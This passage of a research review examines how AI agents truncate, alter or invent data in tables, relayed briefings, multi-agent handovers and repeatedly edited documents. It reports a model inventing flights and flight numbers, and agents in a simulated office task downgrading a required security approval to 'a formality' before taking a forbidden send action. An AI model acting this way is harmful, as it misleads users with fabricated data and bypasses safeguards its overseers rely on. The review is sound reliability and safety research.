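To estimate how often errors carried over, Hoang compared the rows in each wrong answer with the rows in the model's earlier answers. Hoang counted a failure as propagated if every row had already appeared in an earlier answer and filtering that answer could explain the result. Of 177 re-emission failures, 53 (30%) were propagated. The rule counts doubtful cases as propagated, so this figure is an upper bound, and at least 70% of the failures were new errors.

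A turn was more than twice as likely to fail after a failed turn as after a clean one. Table size could explain much of this, because a dialogue about a route with many flights produces many difficult turns in a row, and its failures would cluster even if no error carried over. The comparison doesn't hold table size constant, so it can't separate the effect of table size from that of errors carrying over. Hoang also divided the number of failures per dialogue by the number expected if failures were independent and got 0.95, where a value above 1 would have indicated clustering. But clustering affects where failures occur more than how many there are, so this ratio is weak evidence against it.

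Later turns did not fail more often than earlier ones, as they would if errors built up over a conversation. The failure rates at the first five scored positions were 57%, 58%, 60%, 39% and 55%. Hoang also ran a planned formal test of whether failures accelerate with depth and found no acceleration, but the test had little chance of detecting any. With 57% of first turns failing, the chance of at least one failure by the third turn is already 92% without acceleration, so acceleration could barely raise it.

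A better-designed experiment placed small, medium and large tables at the beginning, middle and end of a dialogue, with each size appearing in every position. At the beginning, the agent correctly re-emitted small tables in 92% of turns, medium tables in 33% and large tables in 0%. Position had no detectable overall effect (p = 0.36), but accuracy on small tables fell from 92% to 75% and then 58% as more large tables came before them. Long conversations may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, but much less than large tables do.

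### Spliced flight numbers and invented flights

Changed values were rare. After repairs to the product's instructions, the model wrote a table from records in its context in 943 turns ("re-emission turns"). In 25 of these (2.7%), it wrote at least one flight number that appeared nowhere in the data.

Most of the errors involved journeys with a connection, which have two flight numbers. The model dropped one of the numbers or combined legs from different journeys. In one case, it changed the second flight number from BR62 to BR68. One answer contained such errors in 24 of its 103 rows. Such an answer would pass schema and row-count checks, and the traveller might only learn of the error when trying to book.

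The 2.7% is best read as a minimum for changed values, because the check tested only whether each flight number appeared somewhere in the data. It would miss two real flight numbers that had been swapped, or a wrong price next to the right flight.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a simulated airline booking in which a tool reported an original payment of $161, but the agent, running on Mistral-Large-3, told the customer it was $131. The customer agreed to pay a $69 difference for an upgrade, and the system charged $209. The benchmark counted the task as a success. The $30 misstatement can't explain the whole $140 discrepancy, so the agent must have made another mistake in working out the upgrade price.

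The AwardWise agent also invented flights when examples in the product's original instructions led the model to answer without searching first. In one run, a traveller looking for flights from London to Rome asked for those under 10,800 points, but the search had never run. The correct table had 27 flights, all at 7,500 points. The model instead wrote a table of two, BA234 at 10,000 points and VS123 at 9,500, neither of which was in the saved data. It then sorted and filtered these two flights for the rest of the conversation. When the search failed in the side-channel version, the traveller saw an empty table and could try again.

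Hoang rewrote the instructions, which ended the inventions except in runs where the search still failed. On the 19 dialogues that were the same before and after the repairs, the share of correct turns rose from 81.4% to 91.3% for the side-channel version but fell from 47.7% to 41.7% for re-emission. Re-emission should have improved if bad instructions had also caused the other errors. Hoang had expected it to rise by about four points and does not explain the fall. The fall suggests that the exact re-emission score is less stable than the confidence intervals imply, though the side-channel version led by more than 33 points both times.

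### Four models, three kinds of failure

Hoang repeated the 339 turns with three other models.

| Model | Re-emission, turns correct (%) | Side channel, turns correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7 | 92.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 | 67.0 |

Stronger models could handle larger tables. When one saved result of 198 flights was cut to different lengths, GPT-4o-mini broke down below 10 rows, Haiku between 10 and 25, and Flash between 50 and 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors up to 25 rows, then declined gradually to 83% at 50 rows, 67% at 100 and 50% at 198. These thresholds are rough because each length had only six runs.

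The failures differed by company. GPT-4o-mini often produced JSON that a program couldn't read, or wrote "21h 55m" in a field that required a whole number. In 13 runs, it produced nothing that could be scored, in four of them because the repeated tables had filled its context window. Haiku tended to leave out the table. In 29 runs, it wrote a correct summary, such as "Found 48 award flights", but attached no flights, and in six more it returned an empty object.

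A program can easily detect most of these failures. A schema check would reject unreadable JSON, a duration of the wrong type or a missing table, and the harness could then ask the model to try again. The scores of 17.4% and 27.1% are therefore not rates of silent corruption.

The two Gemini models were the most accurate of the four, and their mistakes were also the hardest to notice. Their tables were valid and listed real flights, so a schema check would accept them, but the selection of rows was wrong. In pilot runs, Pro returned 74 or 76 flights where the correct table had 77.

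### What the side channel costs and where it fails

With the side channel, a turn took a few seconds and cost about $0.012 at every table size. A re-emitting model has to generate the whole table, so its time and cost grow with the number of rows. When Flash re-emitted the largest tables, a turn took 146 seconds on average and cost 8.7 times as much as a side-channel turn. Re-emission was slightly cheaper for the smallest tables, but no longer cheaper by 25 rows.

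Hoang also calculated the cost per correct answer by dividing the cost of a turn by the share of answers that were correct. For tables of more than 100 rows, a correct answer by re-emission cost $2.53, roughly 200 times as much as with the side channel. Only one re-emission answer at that size was correct, so the multiple is at best a rough estimate. On the 198-row table, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in three of six runs and lowered the cost of a correct answer to $0.67.

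The side channel still depends on the model to understand the request. Of the 26 turns that the Flash version got wrong, 22 had a wrong filter setting. In three others the setting was right but the search had returned too few records, and in one the agent produced no table. A wrong filter returns real flights with correct details, but they are the wrong flights for the request, and the traveller gets no warning of the error, just as with re-emission.

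The filter settings differed from the intended ones in 92 turns, but in 70 of those they still selected exactly the right rows. GPT-4o-mini chose wrong settings more often and with worse consequences, which is the main reason it reached only 67.0% with the side channel.

Ordinary code can also lose data without raising an error. During the study, Hoang found that the product's filter tool didn't accept a range of dates and that the agent framework silently discarded the setting. A traveller who asked for a week of flights got only one day's flights, two instead of six. A bug like this needs fixing only once, whereas a model may drop different rows each time.

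### Reasons for caution

Hoang works for AwardWise, which sells the design that performed best. The company's contracts with the flight-data services don't allow it to publish the records, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on the same data.

Such an interest could affect which results get checked closely. In dialogues about flexible dates, re-emission at first got 16 of 27 turns correct and the side channel got 14. Hoang investigated and found three faults in the expected answers, including one turn that required 64 flights when the correct number was 9. After Hoang corrected the scoring for both versions and ran the test again, the side channel got 25 of 25 turns correct and re-emission got 12. The corrections seem justified, and Hoang reports the original scores. But people tend to look hardest at results they didn't expect, so a fault that favoured the side channel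 might have attracted less attention.

The expected answers also came from the same filter code that the side-channel version uses. If that code had a bug, the side channel would reproduce it and be scored as correct, while a model that filtered properly would be scored as wrong. The hand-derived row counts and the manual check of 99 failures offer some protection, but a second, independently written filter would be better. A shared bug could shift the results by a few points, but it is unlikely to explain why a model listed 20 of 42 flights.

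The comparison also changes two things at once. The side-channel version keeps the original records for later turns, and the model no longer has to write them out. Hoang didn't test a version that kept the records but had the model write each table, which would have separated the two effects. The experiment with 5 to 100 rows partly separates them. It scored only the first filter request, so the model had no earlier table to get wrong, yet accuracy still collapsed. Keeping the records therefore can't be the whole explanation for the difference.

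The models are a further limitation. GPT-4o-mini and Haiku are small, and Google is phasing out Gemini 2.5. Its notice of 1 December 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), announces deprecations and automatic routing for the Gemini 2.5 models, and Gemini 4 is already on sale.

Newer models seem to drop far fewer rows. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) had two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, write nested logistics records as JSON. Each model produced 24 outputs, which should have contained 96 records each. Qwen left out 5 of the 2,304 records and Gemma left out 7, so at least 17 of each model's outputs contained every record. Flash got one table in 18 right at about that size, although its records had fifteen fields instead of four and it also had to filter them. Size may still matter for longer tables, since even the leading models that Wen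 and colleagues tested copied less accurately as the input grew. Current models would probably get Hoang's 100-row tables right much more often than Flash did, but nobody has published a run of the flight dialogues with them.

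## A briefing passed through six agents in a row

In the comparison, Hoang skipped the handover between agents by inserting an exact copy of the records. Zeng's relay experiment measured that handover on its own. Six agents in turn each wrote out a short work briefing in full, using only the previous agent's message, and Zeng counted how many of the original facts remained in each message.

### Twelve facts in five formats

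A program generated each briefing from a template and twelve invented facts about a software migration, an incident or a logistics job. A software briefing names the owner of the work ticket, a reviewer and an on-call contact. It also gives numbers, such as a deadline and a budget, and rules, such as a ban on rolling back the database schema. Because the facts are invented, a model can't fill in a missing one from general knowledge.

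All messages in a chain used the same format, one of five:

- free prose, with no constraints;
- precise prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes verbatim;
- JSON with six fixed keys (title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions);
- triples, with a subject, a relation and an object on each line;
- key-value lines, where the agent makes up a key for each fact.

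In the last three formats, two of the facts might look like this:

```
JSON:       {"people": {"owner": "Felix Okafor"}, "quantities": {"deadline_days": 14}}

triples:    ticket | has owner | Felix Okafor
            ticket | has deadline | 14 days

key-value:  ticket_owner: Felix Okafor
            deadline_days: 14
```

The strong relay model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, relayed 100 briefings in each format. The weak one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, relayed 50 in each format. It is a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Zeng ran it in compressed form on a single consumer graphics card.

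### Counting the facts that survive

Zeng's main measure is question recall. A grader model reads one message, without the original briefing, and answers twelve questions, such as who owns the ticket. If the message doesn't contain the answer, the grader should write "UNKNOWN". A program compares the answers with the original facts. The grader was DeepSeek-v4-flash in every condition. If each relay model had graded its own messages, the weak one might have misread good messages, making its relaying look worse than it was.

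The other measure, string recall, uses a program instead of a grader to search the message for each fact's original wording, ignoring differences such as capital letters. The resulting score can be too high or too low. In the strong model's final messages, string recall was 8.3 percentage points lower than question recall for key-value lines and 4.0 points lower for triples, because the model had reworded facts without changing their meaning. For example, a search for "within 14 days" won't find `deadline_days: 14`.

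With the weak model, string recall was 3 to 5 points too high for three of the formats. If a message swaps the owner and the reviewer, both names still appear in it, so the string search counts both facts as intact.

Both measures treat a missing fact and a wrong one alike. The results therefore combine truncation with altered values.

### What was left after six hops

The table shows question recall for the 50 briefings that both models relayed. The last column shows how much the weak model's recall fell between its first message and its sixth.

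| Format | Strong model, facts left after six hops (%) | Weak model, points lost after the first hop |
|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 100.0 | 14.5 |
| Free prose | 99.8 | 21.8 |
| JSON | 99.7 | 4.7 |
| Triples | 98.5 | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | 97.7 | 14.2 |

Over all 100 briefings, the strong model's lowest score was 97.3%, for key-value lines, and almost all of the loss occurred in the first message. Only free prose kept drifting, by 0.4 points in total. A second strong model, MiMo-v2.5-pro, showed the same pattern in a partial repeat scored by string recall.

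For some uses, 97.3% is still too low. If errors were independent, about 28% of twelve-fact briefings would have at least one fact missing or wrong. The rate with JSON was 99.8% over all 100 briefings, which would reduce that figure to about 2% on the same assumption.

Agents usually do more than relay messages, so Zeng also had each strong agent analyse which item was most urgent before passing the briefing on. The messages became 24 to 53% longer, but recall changed by no more than 1.8 points. Zeng didn't give the weak model this task.

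The share of facts the weak model kept to the end ranged from 61.2% with triples to 81.7% with precise prose. Only 1% of its JSON messages had invalid syntax, but about a quarter of the facts in its JSON chains were missing or wrong by the sixth hop.

### Why JSON started low and then held

The weak model lost many facts when it first converted the briefing into a rigid format. After one hop, precise prose retained 96.2% of the facts, JSON 80.0% and key-value lines 76.5%. The grader may have misread some formats, but this probably explains little of the loss, because it scored the strong model's messages at 97.3% or higher in every format.

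After that first conversion, JSON was the most stable format. Of the facts that were right in JSON after one hop, 94% were still right after six, compared with 74 to 85% in the other formats. JSON rose from fourth of the five formats at the first hop to second at the sixth, where about 75% of the facts were right.

Zeng's explanation is that the fixed keys give each fact a stable place. An agent that receives a list of people under the key "people" returns its list under the same key. With key-value lines, each agent can rename the keys, so `canary_percentage` (the share of users who get a new version first) might become `initial_share` and then `share`, until no reader can tell what the number refers to.

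Key-value lines lost about as much as JSON at the first hop but then drifted three times as far, which counts against the explanation that JSON held steady only because it had lost all the fragile facts at the start. However, Zeng tested only one format with fixed keys, so the stability might also come from JSON's nested structure or from the amount of JSON the model saw in training. A schema doesn't always help, either. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which deals with requirements lost between agents, cites a study in which stating constraints explicitly reduced privacy leaks, but a typed JSON schema did not reliably do better than free text.

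If both effects are real, a chain of weak models might work best when a strong model writes the JSON once and the weak ones pass it on. Zeng suggests this but didn't test it.

### The instruction to keep names and numbers verbatim

With the strong model, precise prose lost nothing in six hops and used 143 tokens per message, compared with 194 for JSON. JSON also led the model to generate about four times as much hidden reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, which the customer pays for. Counting both messages and reasoning, precise prose cost about 63% less.

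The instruction also helped the weak model. After six hops, string recall was 81.5% for precise prose and 70.7% for free prose. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of precise prose, because string recall measures the verbatim wording that the instruction requires.

The gain is still much larger than the one Yang and colleagues got by telling Qwen3-8B not to misquote tables, and the CrewAI developer's two warnings did not stop the agent from altering access tokens. Instructions may help more here because an agent writing free prose is free to round a number or shorten a name, and an instruction can rule that out. Instructions can't do much about slips in a string that the model was already trying to copy exactly.

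The weak model also kept losing facts despite the instruction, at nearly three points per hop, compared with about one for JSON. If both continued at those rates, JSON would preserve more facts than precise prose by the ninth or tenth hop, but Zeng's chains stopped at six.

### A wrong owner from the third hop onwards

Zeng planted an error in the chain to see what would happen to it. The weak model relayed 40 briefings in each format for three hops. A program then replaced the owner's name throughout the third message with a plausible name that appeared nowhere in the briefing. In one software briefing, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. Each chain then continued in two versions, one with the altered message and one with the original, so any later difference between them came from the changed name or from chance.

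In 36 of the 200 chains, the owner's name had disappeared by the third hop, so it could not be replaced with a wrong one. In the other 164, the share of chains with the wrong name still in the sixth message ranged from 83% with key-value lines to 100% with precise prose (all 37 chains). With JSON it was 97%. The right name was still present about as often in the unaltered versions, at 86 to 100%.

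When asked about the owner, the grader gave the wrong name in 76 to 86% of chains. The wrong name appeared in a larger share of chains, probably because some messages kept it but attached it to another role.

No format could have repaired the error. If a second briefing were identical except that Hassan Petrov really did own the ticket, its third message could match the altered one word for word. The fourth agent would then receive the same text in both chains, so any rule that made it correct Petrov to Okafor in the first would also make it introduce an error in the second.

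A format can help catch errors only if it includes something to check a value against, such as the signature on a JWT. JSON keys show where the owner's name goes, but not who the owner is.

The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. The data rule out an average loss of more than three points for JSON and triples, but a loss of up to 13 points remains possible for free prose. An owner's name is also a mild test, because nothing else in the briefing depends on it. A wrong start date could do more harm if a later agent used it to calculate a deadline.

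### Earlier games of telephone

In earlier experiments, messages passed between language models often ended up garbled, as in the children's game of telephone. To reconcile those findings with the strong model's results, Zeng proposes that a message collapses only if the model is weak or if its job is to transform the content rather than pass it on.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The agents had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured tone, reading difficulty and length, but not facts. For each property, they fitted a line to predict a text's final value from its initial one. A flat line means that texts end up with similar values wherever they started. The lines were flattest when agents continued a text and steepest when they rephrased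 it, so a stricter task preserved more of the original. This fits Zeng's proposal, though for tone rather than data.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to facts when models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a £50,000 car. By the tenth round of translation through Thai, the text described a bus being fined $50,000. By the hundredth, it described an explosion and a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation.

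Small models were transforming the text in these chains, which meets both of Zeng's conditions, so we can't tell from them which condition did the damage. Other results from the study suggest both matter. Llama, the better of the two main models, lost facts more slowly than Mistral. French, which is closer to English and probably more common in the training data, did much less harm than Thai.

Mohamed and colleagues also reduced the damage with stricter instructions and a lower temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. At a temperature near zero, a French chain lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed level. Zeng's strong model showed a similar pattern at a temperature of 0.7, so the lower setting may be unnecessary when a capable model copies a short message.

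### The fall from 90.7% to 22.5%

The most dramatic figure Zeng cites comes from *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026). Zeng describes it as accuracy collapsing from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Both numbers are in the paper's first version, from March 2026, but that experiment did not involve relaying a message faithfully.

The task was to answer 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A single GPT-4.1-mini agent that saw the question got 90.7% right. In the chains, the first agent saw the question and was told to write two or three paragraphs on what was being asked and which fields of knowledge were relevant, but "Do NOT answer the question". Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, and the last one had to pick a letter.

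| Set-up with GPT-4.1-mini | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7 |
| Chain of two | 41.2 |
| Chain of three | 43.5 |
| Chain of five | 22.5 |
| Chain of three, passing on probabilities | 75.2 |

Most of the drop came with the first handover. An analysis of the question can leave out the four options, and without them an agent can't know which letter belongs to which answer. The chain of five did no better than random guessing, which would give 25%. In the last row, the first agent wrote down how likely it thought each option was. That chain was as long as the one that scored 43.5%, but its messages contained what the last agent needed.

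The result supports the second half of Zeng's proposal, because a more capable model didn't prevent the loss. Accuracy with o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for a chain of three.

Ao and colleagues also derived a formula for the loss in such a chain. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $M_0$ the original information and $M_1, \dots, M_L$ the messages. $V(M)$ is the expected error, measured as logarithmic loss, of the best possible prediction from message $M$. Then

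$$V(M_L) - V(M_0) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} I(Y; M_{\ell-1} \mid M_\ell).$$

Each term on the right is the information about $Y$ that the previous message contained and the new one lacks. No term can be negative, so a chain without outside information can never regain what it has lost. A term is zero whenever an agent passes on everything relevant, so the formula is compatible with both the collapse to 22.5% and the strong model's nearly perfect relays.

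A related result in the same paper applies to the planted name. Rereading a message can't improve the best decision the message allows, but a new source of information can. In a small example from a November 2026 revision, which reports different experiments, a planner working from short reports got five of eight service assignments right, as did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer who could request the full records got all eight right.

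### Restrictions that survive as remarks

In real pipelines, agents often have to summarise or plan. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to restrictions when such agents hand work to one another. In one of their simulated office tasks, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewing agent notices this, a second agent writes a handover note, and a third chooses an action after reading the note but not the full policy.

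In one run, the note called the security review approval "a formality" that should not block the deadline. The third agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and requested the send anyway. A search for "security review approval" would have found the phrase in the note and counted the fact as preserved. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss "constraint drift," in which a safety restriction may still be in the text but no longer governs what the agents do.

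The restriction survived in every run when the note carried it over directly, and no agent in those runs took a forbidden action. Results were much worse with summaries. The table shows 48 runs for each kind of note.

| Handover note | Restriction weakened or lost (%) | Forbidden action chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction carried over directly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Light summary | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Normal handover | 100.0 | 54.2 |
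| Compressed handover | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Aggressive compression over several hops | 100.0 | 79.2 |

These percentages don't estimate how often restrictions fail in practice. The two most compressed versions also described delivery as agreed on by everyone. All the hops were simulated in a single model response. The third agent was instructed not to let caveats stop it, so a weakened restriction was likely to lead to a forbidden action. In a separate test, the note assigned responsibility for the approval to a later agent, and 60.8% of runs ended in a forbidden action.

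Inserting the full restriction into 64 damaged notes lowered the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Prompting the third agent to check for authorisation lowered the rate to 1.6% but did not repair the notes, so any other agent that read them without such a prompt would have had the same risk of taking a forbidden action.

*EAIR* (2026), a test of ten models in simulated company workflows, found a similar loss at the first handover. Of 146 first summaries, 137 dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty. Errors about the scope of the matter never exceeded 3.3%. As with the missing approval, the models kept the subject but lost the qualification.

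### Is a weak model or a rewriting task always to blame?

DeepSeek V4 Flash appears in both Zeng's experiment and the handover study by Sun and colleagues. When Zeng told the model to pass on everything, it kept at least 97.3% of the facts over six hops. In the handover study, it weakened or lost the restriction in 60.3% of runs without reasoning and 55.9% with it. The materials and scoring differ, but this is about the closest published comparison of the same model doing different jobs. It favours Zeng's view that rewriting can cause heavy losses even with a capable model.

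GPT-5.4 without reasoning, however, weakened the restriction in only 2.9% of runs in the same test and never chose a forbidden action. Across all the main models, summaries that kept the fields describing the restriction led to no forbidden actions, though they still weakened 27.8% of restrictions.

How much is lost depends heavily on what each agent is told to pass on. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 percentage points in pipelines where each stage after the first reads only the previous stage's output. Under one instruction, the sender must pass on a problem's numerical quantities and its exact question. A sender could follow this and still leave out the fact that one quantity is twice another. A longer version also requires every relationship between the quantities.

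Zeng's two conditions, a strong model and a faithful instruction, are not enough for large tables. The briefings had twelve facts and took up fewer than 200 tokens in most messages, whereas a hundred of Hoang's flight records have 1,500 scored fields. Wen and colleagues found that leading models made mistakes even when they only had to copy long, repetitive data. Length is also a problem when a model repeatedly edits whole documents.

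Access to the original also matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in simulated worlds where each agent leaves its successor a short account of what it has learned. All six lost information at the handover. An agent that could read the full record recovered most of the loss when it wrote the same kind of note. Its note also had to be short, so shortening alone can't explain the loss. In Zeng's chains, only the first agent saw the original briefing, so the later agents couldn't have recovered lost facts this way.

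## Documents edited twenty times by a model

Zeng's agents only had to pass on a briefing, and a strong model did that almost without loss. People also ask models to change files, for example to regroup the entries or convert the currency. Measuring the damage from such edits normally requires a correct version of every edited file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, avoids this requirement with a test called DELEGATE-52, which uses pairs of edits that cancel out. If a model carries out an edit and then its inverse, the file should return to its original state, so any remaining difference is damage.

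### A ledger split up and merged again

One of the files is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. In one pair of edits, the model splits the ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A small invented ledger shows what can go wrong.

```
2026-03-04  Venue deposit      Events     450.00
2026-03-04  Domain renewal     Software    18.00
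2026-03-09  Train tickets      Travel      96.50
2026-03-11  Sticker printing   Events     120.00
```

The split should produce three files. Suppose the model writes 69.50 for the train tickets in the travel file. The model merges the files in a new session, where it sees them but not the original ledger, so it copies 69.50 into the merged ledger. A comparison with the original then reveals the error. If the model had left out the domain renewal, the merged ledger would be one entry short.

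This method can also miss errors. If the model puts the sticker-printing entry in the software file but keeps its "Events" label, the merge returns the entry to its original place, so the final ledger is correct even though the split was wrong. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a round trip (their name for an edit followed by its inverse) shows whether the content survived both steps, not how well the model performed either one.

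The instructions also have to make a perfect result possible. Two of the entries above have the same date, so merging by date alone can't restore their original order. The rules for designing edits therefore require information about the original order whenever an edit splits or merges files.

In the main experiment, each model made ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, always starting from the result of the previous one. Let $s$ be the original file and $\hat{s}_n$ the file after $n$ round trips. The reconstruction score after $k$ interactions is

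$$\mathrm{RS@}k(s) = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, and 1 means that nothing of substance has changed. Each domain has its own program to calculate it. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and gives them weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't.

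A model could get a perfect score by returning every file unchanged. To check for this, the team had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified the edit as at least partly attempted in 93.8% of the steps and only partly attempted in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Scores after twenty interactions

DELEGATE-52 has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The file to be edited has 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and each set comes with 5 to 10 pairs of edits. Nineteen models were tested without tools, so they had to write out the whole file for each edit. The table shows the results for eight of them.

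| Model | Score after 2 interactions (%) | After 10 (%) | After 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python files were the exception, with 17 models still scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it reaches that score, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in only 11 of the 52 domains. Even 98% is a low standard for accounts, because if the score fell in proportion to the number of wrong entries, a ledger of 200 entries could pass with four wrong.

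GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip (2 interactions) but were nearly 16 points apart after ten (20 interactions). Laban and colleagues conclude from such cases that short tests can't replace long ones. Short tests don't show how large the loss will become, but they rank the models in nearly the same order as long tests. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between scores after 2 and 20 interactions is about 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

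Repeating the first loss ten times also does not give the final score. The results would be 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41% for GPT 5 and 39% for Kimi, but all three scored higher, Kimi by 25 points.

Part of the reason may be that most sets had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some edits were repeated. In a separate experiment with one set of documents per domain, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1% when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times and at 66.9% when the edits varied. A model that repeats the same conversion may reach a version of the file that it can reproduce. Still, the losses never stopped completely, and GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% when the team extended the main test to 100 interactions.

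### Most of the loss came in sudden drops

The averages declined smoothly, but 80 to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model, came from single round trips in which a file lost at least ten points. Over 20 interactions, 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2% of GPT 5.4's had at least one such drop.

Some of the drops were probably reversible. Gemini's drops added up to 22.2 points per run, but its average score fell by only 19.1, so the score must sometimes have risen again. A model that can't see the original is very unlikely to recover a missing amount, but it may finish a merge that an earlier session left incomplete or repair formatting that the scoring program couldn't read.

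Laban and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from missing content. If the original has $n_{\text{ref}}$ entries and the final version has $n_{\text{gen}}$, the part they attribute to deletion is

$$1 - \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right),$$

and they call the rest of the loss corruption. Suppose a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and a score of 0.80. Deletion then accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for 0.15.

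By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22 to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The counts can mislead, because a ledger that loses five real entries and gains five invented ones shows no deletion. In a separate classification of individual failures, deletion accounted for 28 to 43% across models, a narrower range.

Deletion here is much the same as truncation. "Corruption" is broader than silent corruption because it also includes fabrication and syntax errors, which are rarely silent, so the scores don't measure silent damage alone. But a changed entry is harder to spot than a missing one, so the stronger models' errors may be both rarer and harder to find.

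### Longer files and irrelevant ones

To test the effect of file size, the team took one long document from each of five domains, including accounting and calendars, and shortened it to several lengths. GPT 5.4 then made the same edits at every length.

| File size (tokens) | Score after 2 interactions (%) | After 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 98.4 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 79.0 |
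| 6,000 | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 | 90.1 | 59.9 |

With only five documents at each size, the first column is noisy, but the second falls steadily. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. That drop grew about fivefold, whereas it would have grown tenfold, to about 7 points, if every round trip had added the same loss as the first. Laban and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a snowball effect.

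Accuracy was also lower on Hoang's larger flight tables, but some of those errors came from filtering. In DELEGATE-52, the file is supposed to keep all its content, so filtering errors can't explain the decline.

The main test also gave the models 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that no edit needed. For the ledger, these included a chart of accounts and the organisation's reimbursement policy. Removing these files made little difference at first. After one round trip, the scores of the four GPT models in this comparison changed by between −0.8 and +3.3 points. After ten, all four scored higher, by 2.8 to 8.4 points. An agent's context often contains old tool results that the current step doesn't need, and these might have a similar effect to the extra files.

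Scores also varied with the kind of edit. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, the average fell from 94.0% for edits that required one type of operation, such as sorting, to 82.6% for those that required five. Splitting, merging and classifying, all of which the ledger example involves, were correlated with lower scores. But the correlations were no stronger than −0.08, so knowing that an edit involves a split helps very little in predicting its score.

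*DocOps* (2026), which tests agents on office documents, similarly reports that agents completed individual edits but lost track of the state of the whole document. They almost never succeeded on the most complex Excel tasks, which depend on references between cells.

### Why the file and code tools didn't help

An agent with tools can run a short program that changes one amount in a file without rewriting the rest. To see whether this would reduce the damage, Laban and colleagues gave four models a simple harness with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four models did worse with the tools than without them.

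| Model | Score after 20 interactions, no tools (%) | With tools (%) | Edits made with code alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10 |

The last column explains much of this. The writing tool requires the complete new content of a file, so a model using it must write out the whole file again, just as it would without tools. GPT 5.1 made 81% of its edits this way. The harness lacked the tool that many programming agents have for replacing a single passage, though a model could have done this with a Python script.

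Code was also of limited use for these edits because the team had left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet. To split a ledger by category, for instance, a model may have to read each description and decide where the entry belongs. It could then use code to move the entries, but that takes more planning than writing out the new files.

With tools, the models also processed two to five times as many input tokens, because the harness resends the conversation after every call. But they could ignore the irrelevant files, and they opened only about a fifth of them. That should have helped, which makes the lower scores more surprising.

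For every model except GPT 4.1, most of the gap between scores with and without tools was already there after the first round trip. GPT 5.4 scored 5.1 points lower with tools than without at that stage, and 3.2 points lower at the end. The results combine edits made with code and edits made by rewriting the file, so they can't show whether the code edits did less damage. Comparing the two kinds of edits would be much more informative about the value of tools than the overall scores are.

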